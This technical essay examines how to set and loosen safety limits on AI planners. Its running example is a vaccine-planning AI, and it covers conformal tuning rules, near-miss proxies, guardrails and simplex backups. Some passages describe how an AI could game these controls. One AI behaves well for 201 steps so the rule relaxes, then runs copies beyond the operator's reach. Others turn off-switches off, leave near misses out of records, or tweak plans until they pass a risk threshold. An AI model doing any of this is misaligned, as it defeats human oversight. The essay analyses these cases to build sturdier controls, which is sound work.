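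Suppose the AI can do nothing, carry out a modest vaccine plan with a value of 6 and an impact of 4, or carry out a dangerous plan with a value of 20 and an impact of 20. It does nothing while λ, the weight on impact, is above 1.5, chooses the modest plan between 1.5 and 0.875, and chooses the dangerous one below 0.875. If an operator starts at 3.4 and keeps halving the weight, they will try 3.4, 1.7 and 0.85, and the AI will go straight from inaction to the dangerous plan. Cutting the weight by 10% at a time would have reached the safe range first.

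Lowering λ in small steps doesn't help if no weight makes the AI choose the modest plan. If the dangerous plan's impact is scored at 10 instead of 20, for example, the AI switches to that plan as soon as λ falls below 2, and never chooses the modest one. A cap on impact avoids this failure. Raising the cap from zero allows the modest plan, with an impact of 4, before the dangerous plan, with an impact of 10, however valuable the dangerous plan is. But a cap also fails if the measure gives the dangerous plan the lower score.

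Armstrong and Levinstein had a more general reason to doubt that a safe range exists. The mere news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or the future of AI development, so any useful act might count as a large impact.

Turner and colleagues were more hopeful in 2019, suggesting that a designer could lower the penalty weight until the agent became effective. Their gridworld agents caused side effects when the weight was small. At weights above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and removed every auxiliary option, and the penalty for that outweighed the reward. However, a simpler version of the agent, which did not look ahead, left its off switch alone only at weights above 1, so no weight made that version both do useful work and leave the switch alone. This failure is harmless in a gridworld, but an operator tuning a real system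 by trial and error would discover it when the AI disabled the switch.

### Conformal Decision Theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, replace the operator's judgement with a formula. After each decision, someone records a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1. The next level of strictness is then

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α),

where α is the average loss that people will accept and η is the step size. A loss above α makes the system stricter, and a loss below α relaxes it. (The original paper mostly uses the opposite sign, but here a larger λ always means stricter.)

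The method requires that enough strictness eventually brings losses under control. More exactly, there must be a level λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α. The condition allows K steps because even a very cautious robot can't change course instantly.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After t steps,

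average loss = α + (λ(t+1) − λ(1)) / (ηt).

So the average can exceed α only if the system has become stricter than it was at the start. But λ can't climb far past λ_safe, because after K steps up there the losses average no more than α and the rule stops raising it. The highest it can reach is λ_safe + Kη. Substituting this gives

average loss ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ(1))/η + K] / t,

provided that λ starts no more than η above λ_safe.

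With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, λ_safe = 1 and K = 1, starting λ at 0 gives a bound of 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. Starting λ at 1 gives a bound of 6% after only 100 steps, so starting strict makes the guarantee useful much sooner.

The argument doesn't depend on a world model, which is attractive because it is difficult to set a margin for an imperfect one. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In a stock-trading simulation, Lekeufack and colleagues gave the trader forecasts that were slightly worse than useless, and the rule still held its yearly losses to the 25% target.

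The guarantee still covers only averages. The same researchers simulated a robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians, with the rule adjusting how strongly the robot avoided people to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds and hit someone, and a very cautious one never got across. The robot controlled by the rule crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of the four step sizes. At the smallest step size, it adapted too slowly and hit someone, even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target.

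### Tuning an impact penalty automatically

Overman and Bayati use this rule to set the weight on their penalty, which is based on overseers' comparisons of each action with a cautious default. They first prove that a large enough finite weight eliminates losses, assuming that the default is harmless and every alternative has a penalty above zero. At that weight, the penalties outweigh any advantage of the alternatives, so the AI always takes the default.

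How high that weight has to be depends on the overseers. If no action beats the default by more than B points, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then a weight of B/κ is enough. With B = 10 and κ = 2, a weight of 5 is enough. If the overseers barely notice harmful actions and κ is only 0.1, B/κ rises to 100. A system that starts at zero then has to raise the weight twenty times as far, and it may keep causing losses until it gets there.

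Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that researchers use to measure whether agents lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for reward, and five overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. In ten runs of 100 steps each on one game, the averages were:

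| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Unrestricted | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates are close to the targets. The rate for the 5% target was slightly high, probably because λ started at zero and 100 steps were too few for the early losses to average out. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small lead of 55.5 over 54.0 is not meaningful, but the agent could evidently commit far fewer violations in this game with little loss of reward. In a second game, reducing violations lowered the reward more. The agent with a 15% target earned 343 with 12.0% violations, while the unrestricted agent earned 435 with 30% violations.

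The games also gave the rule unusually good information, because separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations at every step. A relatively harmless default was always available too. A health ministry may wait weeks to learn of a shortage, and its default of doing nothing is harmful in an epidemic. In bad situations in the games, Overman and Bayati counted only the violations beyond those of the least harmful action, which seems sensible for an epidemic too. They also prove that reporting delays of up to D steps add at most D to the total loss the bound allows. Consistent reporting errors, unlike random ones, do not average out over time. If a third of shortages go unreported, a rule that holds recorded shortages at 5% leaves the true rate at 7.5%.

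A gridworld experiment in the same paper compares this adjustable weight with the fixed weight of the original attainable-utility method. An agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and it causes harm by entering occupied squares. Over 70 steps the results were:

| | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in summer | 88 | 61 |
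| Longest wait in summer | 24 steps | 14 steps |
| Harm in winter | 19 | 55 |
| Squares visited in winter | 19 | 36 |

In summer, the adjusted weight did better on both measures. In longer runs, the two methods caused harm on about the same share of steps (22.5% and 22.9%), but the adjusted weight earned more reward (70 against 62). This is good evidence that no fixed weight suits a changing environment.

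In the winter figures, the adjusted agent did almost three times as much harm as the fixed one, because the rule relaxes whenever losses fall below the target. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since the agent explored far more. They may well be right about harms that people have agreed to tolerate at a certain rate. But a system meant to prevent a catastrophe should not respond to a safe season by letting harm rise back toward the target.

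### Why quiet periods are misleading

A worked example shows the problem. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a safe step changes λ by 0.1 × (0 − 0.05), or −0.005, and a full loss changes it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.05), or +0.095. Nineteen safe steps cancel one loss, so the rule averages one loss in twenty steps. Two hundred safe steps in a row lower λ by 1.

Suppose λ starts at 2, and when λ is below 1 the AI prefers a plan that leaves 12 copies of itself running beyond the operator's reach. For 200 steps nothing goes wrong, because the penalty is heavy enough to rule that plan out. The rule lowers λ after each of these steps, even though they are evidence that the strict setting works, not that a looser one would. After one more step without incident, λ is 0.995, and the AI carries out the plan. The loss then raises λ to 1.09, which would prevent the same plan next time, but the copies are already beyond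 the operator's reach. An AI that wanted this outcome could also exploit the rule deliberately by behaving well for 201 steps.

A lower target doesn't solve the problem. With α at 10⁻⁷, each step without observed harm lowers λ by only 10⁻⁸, so lowering it by one unit takes 100 million steps. At 10,000 plans a year, that is 10,000 years, so a limit that starts too strict will stay too strict. Raising η lowers λ faster, but then the limit again loosens just because no harm has been observed.

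The guarantee has the same weakness. Multiplying the bound by t gives the total loss it allows:

total loss ≤ αt + (λ_safe − λ(1))/η + K.

If λ starts at λ_safe and K is 1, this bound is αt + 1, which allows one catastrophe however small α is. Starting λ higher can remove that allowance, but only by keeping λ longer in the range where the AI does nothing risky.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, raise a similar objection even for ordinary harms. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows errors in at most 5% of the answers its medical AI releases. A cluster of errors in the first thousand answers breaches the contract, even if the average over the next hundred thousand is good.

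### What can stand in for a catastrophe

Designers can't tune a limit on catastrophes by waiting for them to happen, so they might tune it on something more common. They would then need an assumption about how that relates to catastrophes.

For the vaccine plan, a near miss might be a purchase that leaves other users with less than two weeks' stock of filters. If one near miss in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe, limiting near misses to one plan in 10,000 limits catastrophes to one in ten million. This assumes the ratio stays the same after tuning, which is doubtful. An AI under pressure to avoid near misses may shift towards dangers that give no warning, such as a copy of itself on an unknown server, or leave near misses out of its records.

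A finer method scores how close *every* plan came to disaster and extrapolates from the worst scores. Suppose one plan in 10 leaves other users with less than eight weeks' stock, one in 100 with less than six, and one in 1,000 with less than four. If the pattern continues, one in 100,000 will leave them with nothing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applied this idea to the probability that a language model produces a harmful response. Its forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 samples, made from 900 samples, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time.

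Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that such a forecast assumes the pattern continues as far as the forecast reaches and the test cases include the kinds that produce the worst results. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. Omitting a kind of case from the test set pushes the forecast lower, which is the wrong direction for a backstop. For example, if no test plan involved the hidden subcontractor who also needs the filters, the pattern in the stock figures would be falsely reassuring.

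Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the pattern used to forecast them. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst risks. The idea is appealing for backstops because a system whose near misses are informative is much easier to regulate. But the improvement was smaller on the toxic prompts, and nobody has shown that the method works for plans that affect a whole economy.

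Lesser harms are another substitute. Brief delays to a cosmetic product happen often enough for the automatic rule to work, and people can correct them, so an average is the appropriate target. Using these delays to set a limit on catastrophes assumes that the same plans cause both. But an AI could prevent nearly all small delays by stockpiling an enormous number of filters. Recorded losses would fall and the rule would become less strict, even though the acquisition limit is meant to prevent the AI from controlling such a large reserve.

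Simulation allows designers to observe catastrophes without suffering them. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of their method for this, assuming that losses never fall as the system becomes more permissive. It tries different settings on n simulated cases and picks the most permissive one whose average loss is no more than

α − (1 − α)/n.

The subtraction treats the next, unseen case as a total loss. Even if no simulated case goes wrong, meeting a target of 10⁻⁷ again takes millions of cases.

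*SCARCE* (2026) builds on subset simulation, which needs fewer runs because it breaks a very rare event into a series of more likely ones. A one-in-ten-million shortage might consist of seven stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. At 1,000 runs per stage, estimating its probability takes 7,000 runs. The technique needs a measure of how close each case is to the rare event. Weeks of remaining stock would work for filters, but jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into breaking its rules, have no natural measure, so *SCARCE* tries to learn one from data.

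However many runs designers can afford, simulation finds only the catastrophes that the world model contains.

The substitutes are therefore much better grounds for tightening a backstop than for loosening it. A sudden rise in near misses is worth acting on even if nobody knows how many of them lead to catastrophe, but a fall might mean only that the danger has moved elsewhere.

### What evidence justifies loosening

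Keeping the limit where it is until someone produces evidence that a looser one is acceptable is safer than the automatic rule, which loosens the limit unless something goes wrong.

Khosravi and Huo's method keeps a running score for each candidate setting, like the money of a gambler who bets that the setting is safe. Suppose each error halves the score. With an error budget of 5%, fair odds then multiply it by about 1.026 for each correct answer. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the chance that the score ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so a setting passes when its score grows that much. A run of 116 correct answers is enough. The system uses the most permissive setting that has passed, and releases nothing if none has.

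Adjusting strictness from observed results suits the hospital because an automatic checker can grade an answer whether or not the hospital releases it. It suits purchases less well, because nobody can observe the effects of a purchase that never took place. For catastrophes, establishing safety this way would take an impossibly long run of correct answers, so safety must still rest mainly on proof.

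*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) reweights past results to estimate the risk of a looser version of an AI. Suppose the AI has made 1,000 plans, of which 20 were large orders, and one of those caused the only shortage. If a looser version would place large orders in 10% of its plans instead of 2%, each of the 20 counts five times, and the estimated risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The method also treats the next plan as a failure with the greatest possible weight, which brings the estimate to about 1%. It starts at the most cautious setting, tries progressively looser ones, and stops when the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

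The resulting guarantee covers average risk and assumes that conditions stay the same. It also doesn't extend to kinds of actions the AI has never taken. If a cap has blocked every order above 10% of supply, reweighting the results of smaller orders can't show how risky larger ones would be.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven safely through a city's autumn and winter. It argues that this record can't automatically count in full for spring and summer, when traffic, light and weather differ. Loosening a backstop also changes the conditions, because it allows plans that have never been carried out before.

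### A procedure for loosening

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy self-driving cars in stages, keeping the risk small at first and using the record of safe driving as evidence for the next stage. A ministry could loosen its cap on filter purchases in a similar way.

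1. **Fix the settings in advance.** The ministry might list caps of 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%, and agree to test them in that order.
2. **Examine the plans that the next step would admit.** Moving from 10% to 12% changes the verdict only on orders between those figures. The verifier should show that such plans fit within the risk budget, margin included, and testers should check which dangerous plans in their test set would now pass.
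3. **Keep the step small enough to repair.** If every newly admitted order turned out badly, other users should still be able to manage on their stocks until the ministry could replace the filters.
4. **Limit the number of plans in the trial.** If the AI makes 200 purchases a week and a shortage takes eight weeks to appear, 1,600 purchases will go through before the first result. A trial of 20 would reveal a common problem at much lower cost.
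5. **Return to the previous setting at the first warning.** One near miss of a kind agreed beforehand should be enough, with no need for a meeting. The ministry should try the looser setting again only after someone has explained what happened.

The fixed order in the first step limits the chance of approving an unsafe setting. If officials tested ten unsafe settings separately, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be about 40%. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed sequence testing, in which testers start with the most promising setting and stop at the first failure. An unsafe setting can then pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, so the chance that any unsafe setting passes is at most 5%.

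The cap should return to its earlier level after some changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new AI model, a new supplier, a revised world model, or a run of outcomes outside the range the world model predicted can each make the previous results irrelevant.

How much of this a ministry can automate depends on whether it can observe the harm often and put it right.

| Limit | How it should loosen | What should tighten it |
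|---|---|---|
| Brief delays to non-essential goods | Automatically, by the loss rule | Recorded losses above the target |
| Share of a critical supply | One step at a time, after review | One near miss or a change in conditions |
| Control the AI keeps after a task | Only by a deliberate decision | Any control that nobody can account for |
| Copies the operator can't shut down | Never; the cap stays at zero | Not applicable |
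| Irreversible loss of options | Only by a deliberate decision, on the strength of a proof | Any sign that the cost of reversal was underestimated |

The total risk budget and the rules for loosening should also never loosen automatically. Otherwise an AI with a long enough clean record could earn the right to change how people judge its record.

Trials that take eight weeks each are too slow to run during an epidemic. The ministry should therefore work through the sequence between epidemics, using drills and small real orders, so that it already knows how large a cap it can defend when one begins.

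Tightening the cap back to 10% stops the next large order but doesn't return the filters the AI has already bought. Each order in a trial should therefore include a way to reverse it, such as a right to cancel or an agreed buyer for unused filters.

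## Getting good plans approved without loosening the limit

Raising a cap on purchases from 10% to 12% of supply gets more good plans approved, but it also allows any dangerous plan that buys 11%. People can sometimes get good plans approved without giving up safety by keeping the limit, the risk threshold and the margin fixed and changing the plan, or the evidence for it, until it passes. This is slower than raising the cap, and some plans will still fail.

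*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) gives a reason to expect that AI agents can be kept safe without losing much performance. It studies agents behind a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Oh proves that if the filter is permissive enough, an agent that learns behind it can eventually do as well as the best safe agent. In simulations, the filtered agents broke no safety rules during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones. But a conservative limit may not be permissive enough for the theorem to apply, and a guarantee about eventual performance is little help to a ministry dealing with a single epidemic.

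### Sending a plan back with reasons

An AI can fix a rejected plan more easily if it learns why the plan failed. In Dalrymple's 2024 design, the proof checker returns a counterexample or an informative error message, so the AI can revise its work until the proof succeeds. The counterexample might be a set of circumstances in which the plan would violate the specification.

Suppose 100 filters are for sale. Other users need 30 of them, or 80 if the ministry's records omit a subcontractor. The AI plans to order 40, and the verifier gives the missing subcontractor as a counterexample, because only 60 filters would be left. The AI could cut the order to 20, or it could still order 40 but install only 20 and keep the rest sealed, under a contract that lets the ministry return them. If the subcontractor turns up, the 20 sealed filters go back on sale, leaving the 80 that other users need.

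Splitting a commitment into stages like this works only if the ministry can reverse the first stage faster than the harm develops. Here the subcontractor has to turn up before the other users have bought the remaining 60 filters, and the supplier has to honour the contract. The ministry also has to accept the delay, and it probably has to pay for the right to return the filters.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, measured the effect of giving an agent reasons when its plan is unsafe. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a user's request or in material that an agent reads. The user's own task is still legitimate, so blocking everything would stop that too. They trained a guard to label each planned action "proceed", "refuse" or "update". With "update", the guard explains the problem and the agent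 revises its plan, up to three times.

Averaged over four agents and two kinds of injection, the results were:

| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| Same process, guard without the special training | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| Same process, trained guard | 10.4% | 68.6% |

The trained guard improved both safety and usefulness compared with having no guard. It provided somewhat less safety than the untrained guard but was much more useful. Revisions added a modest amount of time, since 93% of the plans that needed revision reached a final verdict after one more round.

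Explaining a rejection also helps an AI that is trying to get a dangerous plan approved. If the backstop misses 1% of dangerous plans and each revision is an independent attempt, the AI has a 3% chance of success in three attempts and a 63% chance in 100, so the operator should limit the number of revisions. Returning a fact about the world, such as the missing subcontractor, is also safer than returning a risk score, because the AI can adjust the plan until its score is just below the threshold.

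### Recovery in place of refusal

Revising a plan doesn't help once it is under way and going wrong. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when an AI stops steering a car that is approaching an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, takes over and tries to return the system to safety.

The designer first chooses a function ℓ(s) that measures how far a state s is from failure. For a car, this could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For the filter supply, it could be the number of weeks' stock that other users have, minus a required two weeks. In simplified form, the safety value of a state is

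V(s) = max over policies of [min over future times t of ℓ(s_t)].

V is the system's smallest margin from failure under the safest policy, or way of acting from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guardrail blocks any action that would make V negative and substitutes the action with the highest safety value, so it uses the same calculation to determine when to intervene and what to do instead.

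Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate these values from simulated outcomes, such as collisions. When the model did all the steering in a driving simulation, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the best realistic alternative, which learned from another model's judgements of single actions. A version with full access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85.2% of runs.

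They also protected other AI drivers with guardrails that intervened only when they detected danger. One guardrail stopped the run. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the crash, but it got no more cars to the goal than having no guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy to it barely helped because its monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash, and by then it was often too late to recover. Similarly, an alarm that sounds when a hospital uses its last filter comes too late if new ones take a month to arrive.

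ReGuard still failed in 18.8% of the runs it steered. It also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy could not keep the car safe. The method also needs a reliable simulator and a specification fixed before training. The design is worth copying, but a backstop against catastrophe needs stronger evidence that recovery will work.

### Keeping a proven way out

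Engineers can get that evidence with the simplex architecture. It pairs a simple backup with a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, and adds a switch between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

In the traditional version, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which can be very difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each backup plan as it arises instead:

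1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller proposes what to do afterwards to reach a situation that is safe indefinitely.
3. A decision module uses the world model to check the action and the backup plan together.
4. If they pass, the system takes the action and stores the rest of the backup plan. If they fail, or the check takes too long, the system follows the last backup plan that passed.

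The system therefore always has a checked backup plan, even if both controllers are faulty. This guarantee requires an accurate model and a safe backup plan at the start. Dalrymple's proposal for ARIA uses the same idea, and in 2026 Ammann still envisaged certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together.

This permits bolder action because the verifier only has to show that the next action leaves a way out, not predict everything the AI will do later. Mehmood and colleagues simulated four F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. An existing collision-avoidance method kept them at least 5,342 feet apart by making large detours. The simplex system, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, let them pass at 1,600 feet on much straighter paths. It was also safer with three aircraft, keeping them at least 1,602 feet apart, while the existing method let two come within 175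 feet of each other.

A bad backup can still make the system too strict. Mehmood and colleagues note that a decision module could be perfectly safe by rejecting every new proposal. The main controller keeps full control only if its actions always leave a way out, the backup controller can find one, and the decision module recognises it. A ministry can therefore get more plans approved by arranging better ways out, such as return contracts, a reserve of filters or a spare factory, though these cost money even if nobody uses them.

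Some actions have no backup. Nobody can take back an injection, or retrieve a copy of an AI from a machine they can't find. Switching a system off isn't always safe either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car in motion. In the F-16 study, the aircraft started with a plan to circle forever, but a real aircraft would run out of fuel. When no lasting backup exists, the verifier has to show that the action itself is safe, or block it.

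### Approving a shorter period

A plan that fails verification for a full year may pass for a single month, because the verifier has less to predict. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. If the AI fails the new check, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. For the vaccine plan, officials might be able to bound the risk that a new strain takes over within the next four weeks, but not within a year.

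Renewal takes repeated work and makes long contracts difficult. According to the paper, verification should take less work as developers reuse specifications and methods for new AI systems, and so should renewals. The approvals still have to share one risk budget. If society allows a total risk of 10⁻³ a year, each of 52 weekly approvals can carry a risk of only about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Approving plans for short periods can also hide harms that appear later. Suppose a filter shortage takes eight weeks to develop, but the verifier checks only the week it is approving. Every weekly plan passes, and by the time the first shortage appears, eight weeks of orders are already causing more shortages. The verifier should check the effects of one week's actions over a much longer period. This is harder than predicting a single week, but easier than also having to predict a year of the AI's decisions.

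If nobody can predict a plan's later effects, the verifier could require that the harm still be preventable at the end of each week. That works for filters that the ministry can return, but not for a vaccine side effect that appears after two years, when millions of people may already have had the injection.

### Gathering evidence about one uncertainty

If one uncertainty caused the rejection, investigating it may be easier than changing the plan. The order for 40 filters narrowly failed because the analysts' average was 0.00101, above the threshold of 0.001. This was almost entirely due to the 1% chance that the missing subcontractor exists.

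Suppose officials survey every firm that might use the filter, and the survey has a 95% chance of finding a missing user if there is one. If it finds nobody, the probability that one exists falls to

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0005.

The average risk falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the plan passes comfortably at the same threshold. (A worst-case rule would still reject it unless the analysts could justify dropping the subcontractor model.)

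A survey is worthwhile if its chance of getting the plan approved, multiplied by the value approval would add, exceeds its cost. Suppose vaccine production lasts 12 weeks, each installed filter makes 10,000 doses a week, and the survey takes four weeks. The AI can use 20 filters in the meantime. A clear result then allows another 20 for the remaining eight weeks, which makes 1.6 million more doses, worth £32 million at £20 each. The chance of a clear result is about 99%, so the expected gain is about £31.7 million, far more than the £200,000 the survey costs.

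Other uncertainties may not be worth investigating. If officials had only a 0.5% chance of learning whether a neighbouring government was about to stockpile filters, the expected gain would be £160,000, less than the same survey would cost. They should also decide in advance which results would justify approval. Otherwise they may keep commissioning surveys until they get the answer they want.

Firms may not want to reveal their stocks. Ammann's programme is interested in proofs that others can check without seeing the sensitive information behind them. A firm might use one to show that it has enough filters without revealing how many. This would help keep the number confidential, but the proof would rely on the firm's records, which could be wrong.

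### Letting a specific proof satisfy a general limit

The vaccine plan runs 200 copies of the AI, so it would exceed a general cap of 100. But the cap is meant to keep copies under control, and there may be another way to show that they are.

Let C(π) mean that plan π stays within the cap, and let D(π) mean that all its copies run in a data centre they provably can't leave, with a proven shutdown date. If each condition is sufficient for safety on its own, so is "C(π) or D(π)". Accepting D as an alternative to C can therefore enlarge the approved set, whereas an extra requirement could only shrink it. No unsafe plan gets through, provided D really is sufficient.

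*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that parts of such a proof may be feasible fairly soon. It lists AI hardware that provably works only in a certain place or for a limited time, or has a remote off switch. In a DARPA programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Ammann notes that proving a system correct has historically scaled poorly with its size, and a data centre is a very large system.

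The proof also has to describe the machines in the building. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because a regulator who did not verify the system needs a reason to believe the proof applies to it. The proof must cover the shutdown too, including handing the schedule over to staff or simpler software. Otherwise, officials will keep postponing the shutdown. The chance that any of these assumptions is wrong counts towards the risk budget.

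### Human exceptions

Officials can write exceptions into a limit before anyone needs them. Dai and Wang's rules for coding agents have an "Unless" field for permitted cases and an "Instead" field for a safe alternative. For example, an agent may not change a test to hide a bug unless its task is to correct the test. Instead, it should fix the code. Testers can check these exceptions like any other part of a rule. Exceptions don't eliminate excessive caution, though. Some legitimate work was still lost in Dai and Wang's tests.

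Exceptions granted after a rejection are riskier. The backstop that rejected 99 of 100 dangerous plans also rejected 49,995 good ones. If officials grant exceptions to a random 10% of these rejected plans, false rejections fall by a tenth, but the number of dangerous plans that get through rises from one to about 11. Officials would hopefully do better than chance, but it is not encouraging that the paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

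The case for an exception is strongest when a plan seems to meet the threshold but the verifier can't prove that it does. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻³, the best proven bound on the plan's risk is 10⁻², and simulations put the risk at 10⁻⁴. Officials who approve the plan accept weaker evidence, but they don't knowingly accept more risk than the threshold allows. If the simulations also put the risk at 10⁻², an exception would give one applicant a looser threshold.

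An independent board should grant the exception, not the ministry that wants the plan or the AI's developer. Its members should represent the people at risk, such as patients who need the other medicine. Dalrymple's design keeps specifications under version control, and the board could record an exception the same way, as a temporary change that covers one plan. The record should include the reason, the evidence, the approvers' names, an expiry date and the estimated risk, which counts against the annual risk budget. If that budget is 10⁻³, a plan with a risk of 10⁻⁴ uses a tenth of it, and one with a risk of 10⁻² would use ten years' worth.

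Exceptions can gradually make a limit meaningless. Applicants copy whatever argument worked last time, and reviewers who have approved 50 plans without an accident become less willing to reject the next one. But even if each of those plans had a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would be a 61% chance that all 50 would pass without one. The board should therefore grant no more than a fixed number of exceptions per year. If it keeps granting them for the same reason, it should propose changing the limit and have the change tested properly. It should never make exceptions for copies the operator can't shut down, because nobody could correct the mistake.

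### What happens to the vaccine plan

Combining these options gives the following results for the AI's original plan, including the features of its dangerous version:

| Part of the plan | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering 40 of the 100 filters | Install 20 and keep 20 sealed and returnable | Passes |
| Installing the other 20 | Wait for the survey | Passes if it finds no missing user; otherwise the filters go back |
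| Keeping control of filters after the task | Officials hold the payment account, and unused filters go back to the supplier | Passes |
| Running 200 copies in the ministry's data centre | Prove containment, shutdown and a safe handover | Passes, with regular renewal |
| Running 12 copies beyond the operator's reach | None would make them safe | Stays blocked |
| Converting factories to one strain | Allow only conversions that staff can reverse within eight weeks | Passes |
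| Permanently ruining the lines for other strains | None would make it reversible | Stays blocked |

The AI can still do the work of the 12 outside copies by sending orders from the data centre in a fixed format. This will probably be slower, but suppliers can read the orders without a copy of the AI.

The original plan would have made 4.8 million doses in 12 weeks with 40 filters. Using only 20 filters throughout would make 2.4 million. The staged plan makes 4 million if the survey finds no missing user, which recovers two-thirds of the lost production. Waiting for the survey still means 800,000 fewer doses than the original plan, and during an epidemic some people may die because of that delay.

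Vaccinating people is harder to divide into reversible stages. The ministry could start with 30,000 people, which would give it about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. It could then stop before vaccinating millions, but it couldn't undo the first injections and would miss a side effect that takes a year to appear. This part of the plan has to rely on clinical trials and the medical requirements for the vaccine.

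Even a very good vaccine would fail ARIA's example specification because of its rare serious reactions, and no return contract, backup controller or survey can change that. To get the vaccine approved, people would have to change what the specification measures.
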